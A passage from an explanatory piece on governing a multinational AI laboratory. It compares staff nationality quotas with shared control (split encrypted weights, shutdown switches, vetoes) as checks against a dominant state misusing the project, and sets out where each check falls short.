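| What a dominant state might try | What a staff quota would do | What shared control would do |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model that the others oppose | Let foreign staff warn their colleagues and governments | Block the release unless enough founders agree |
| Copy the weights in secret | Make it more likely that someone notices | Prevent it while the weights are encrypted |
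| Seize the data centres on its territory | Very little, since the host can expel foreign staff | Let other founders shut them down, if the switches still work |
| Steer everyday research towards its own interests | Give other nationalities some say in the work | Very little, unless the board approves research plans |

Shared control works better than a quota when a dominant state wants one specific thing and the others want to stop it. A quota helps more with the many small choices that never reach a board. But its effect on those choices would be hard to prove, and would shrink as AI systems took over more of the work.

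Split weights are vulnerable while a model is running, because a laboratory normally has to decrypt the weights to run it. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and a government that sent soldiers to a data centre could try to copy the weights while they were decrypted. Shutting down the data centre would not help once someone had removed a copy. Better hardware might make copying harder, and Brundage wants governments and companies to develop secure chips and data centres before they pool their most advanced work.

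Forethought leaves open how many founders would have to agree to use the switches. If each founder could shut down the laboratory alone, New Zealand could stop a project in which it held perhaps 2 per cent of the equity, and might use that power to bargain over something unrelated. If several founders had to agree, the United States would have more time to act before they agreed.

Scher and colleagues would share control differently. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until it is safe, under an agreement led by the United States and China. A council, at first made up of those two countries, would decide by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Each would limit the other, but all other countries would depend on both. This resembles the Security Council veto more than a system for reducing the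 power of dominant states.

Shared control would also require each founder to station its own technicians at the main sites, with a right to test the equipment without notice. A founder in Europe cannot tell from a distance whether a switch in an American data centre still works or whether someone has made an extra copy of the weights. A nationality rule would have a clear purpose for these few posts. Unlike the rest of the staff, the technicians would have to answer to their own governments, and the host would have to accept foreign officials in some of the most sensitive buildings in the country.
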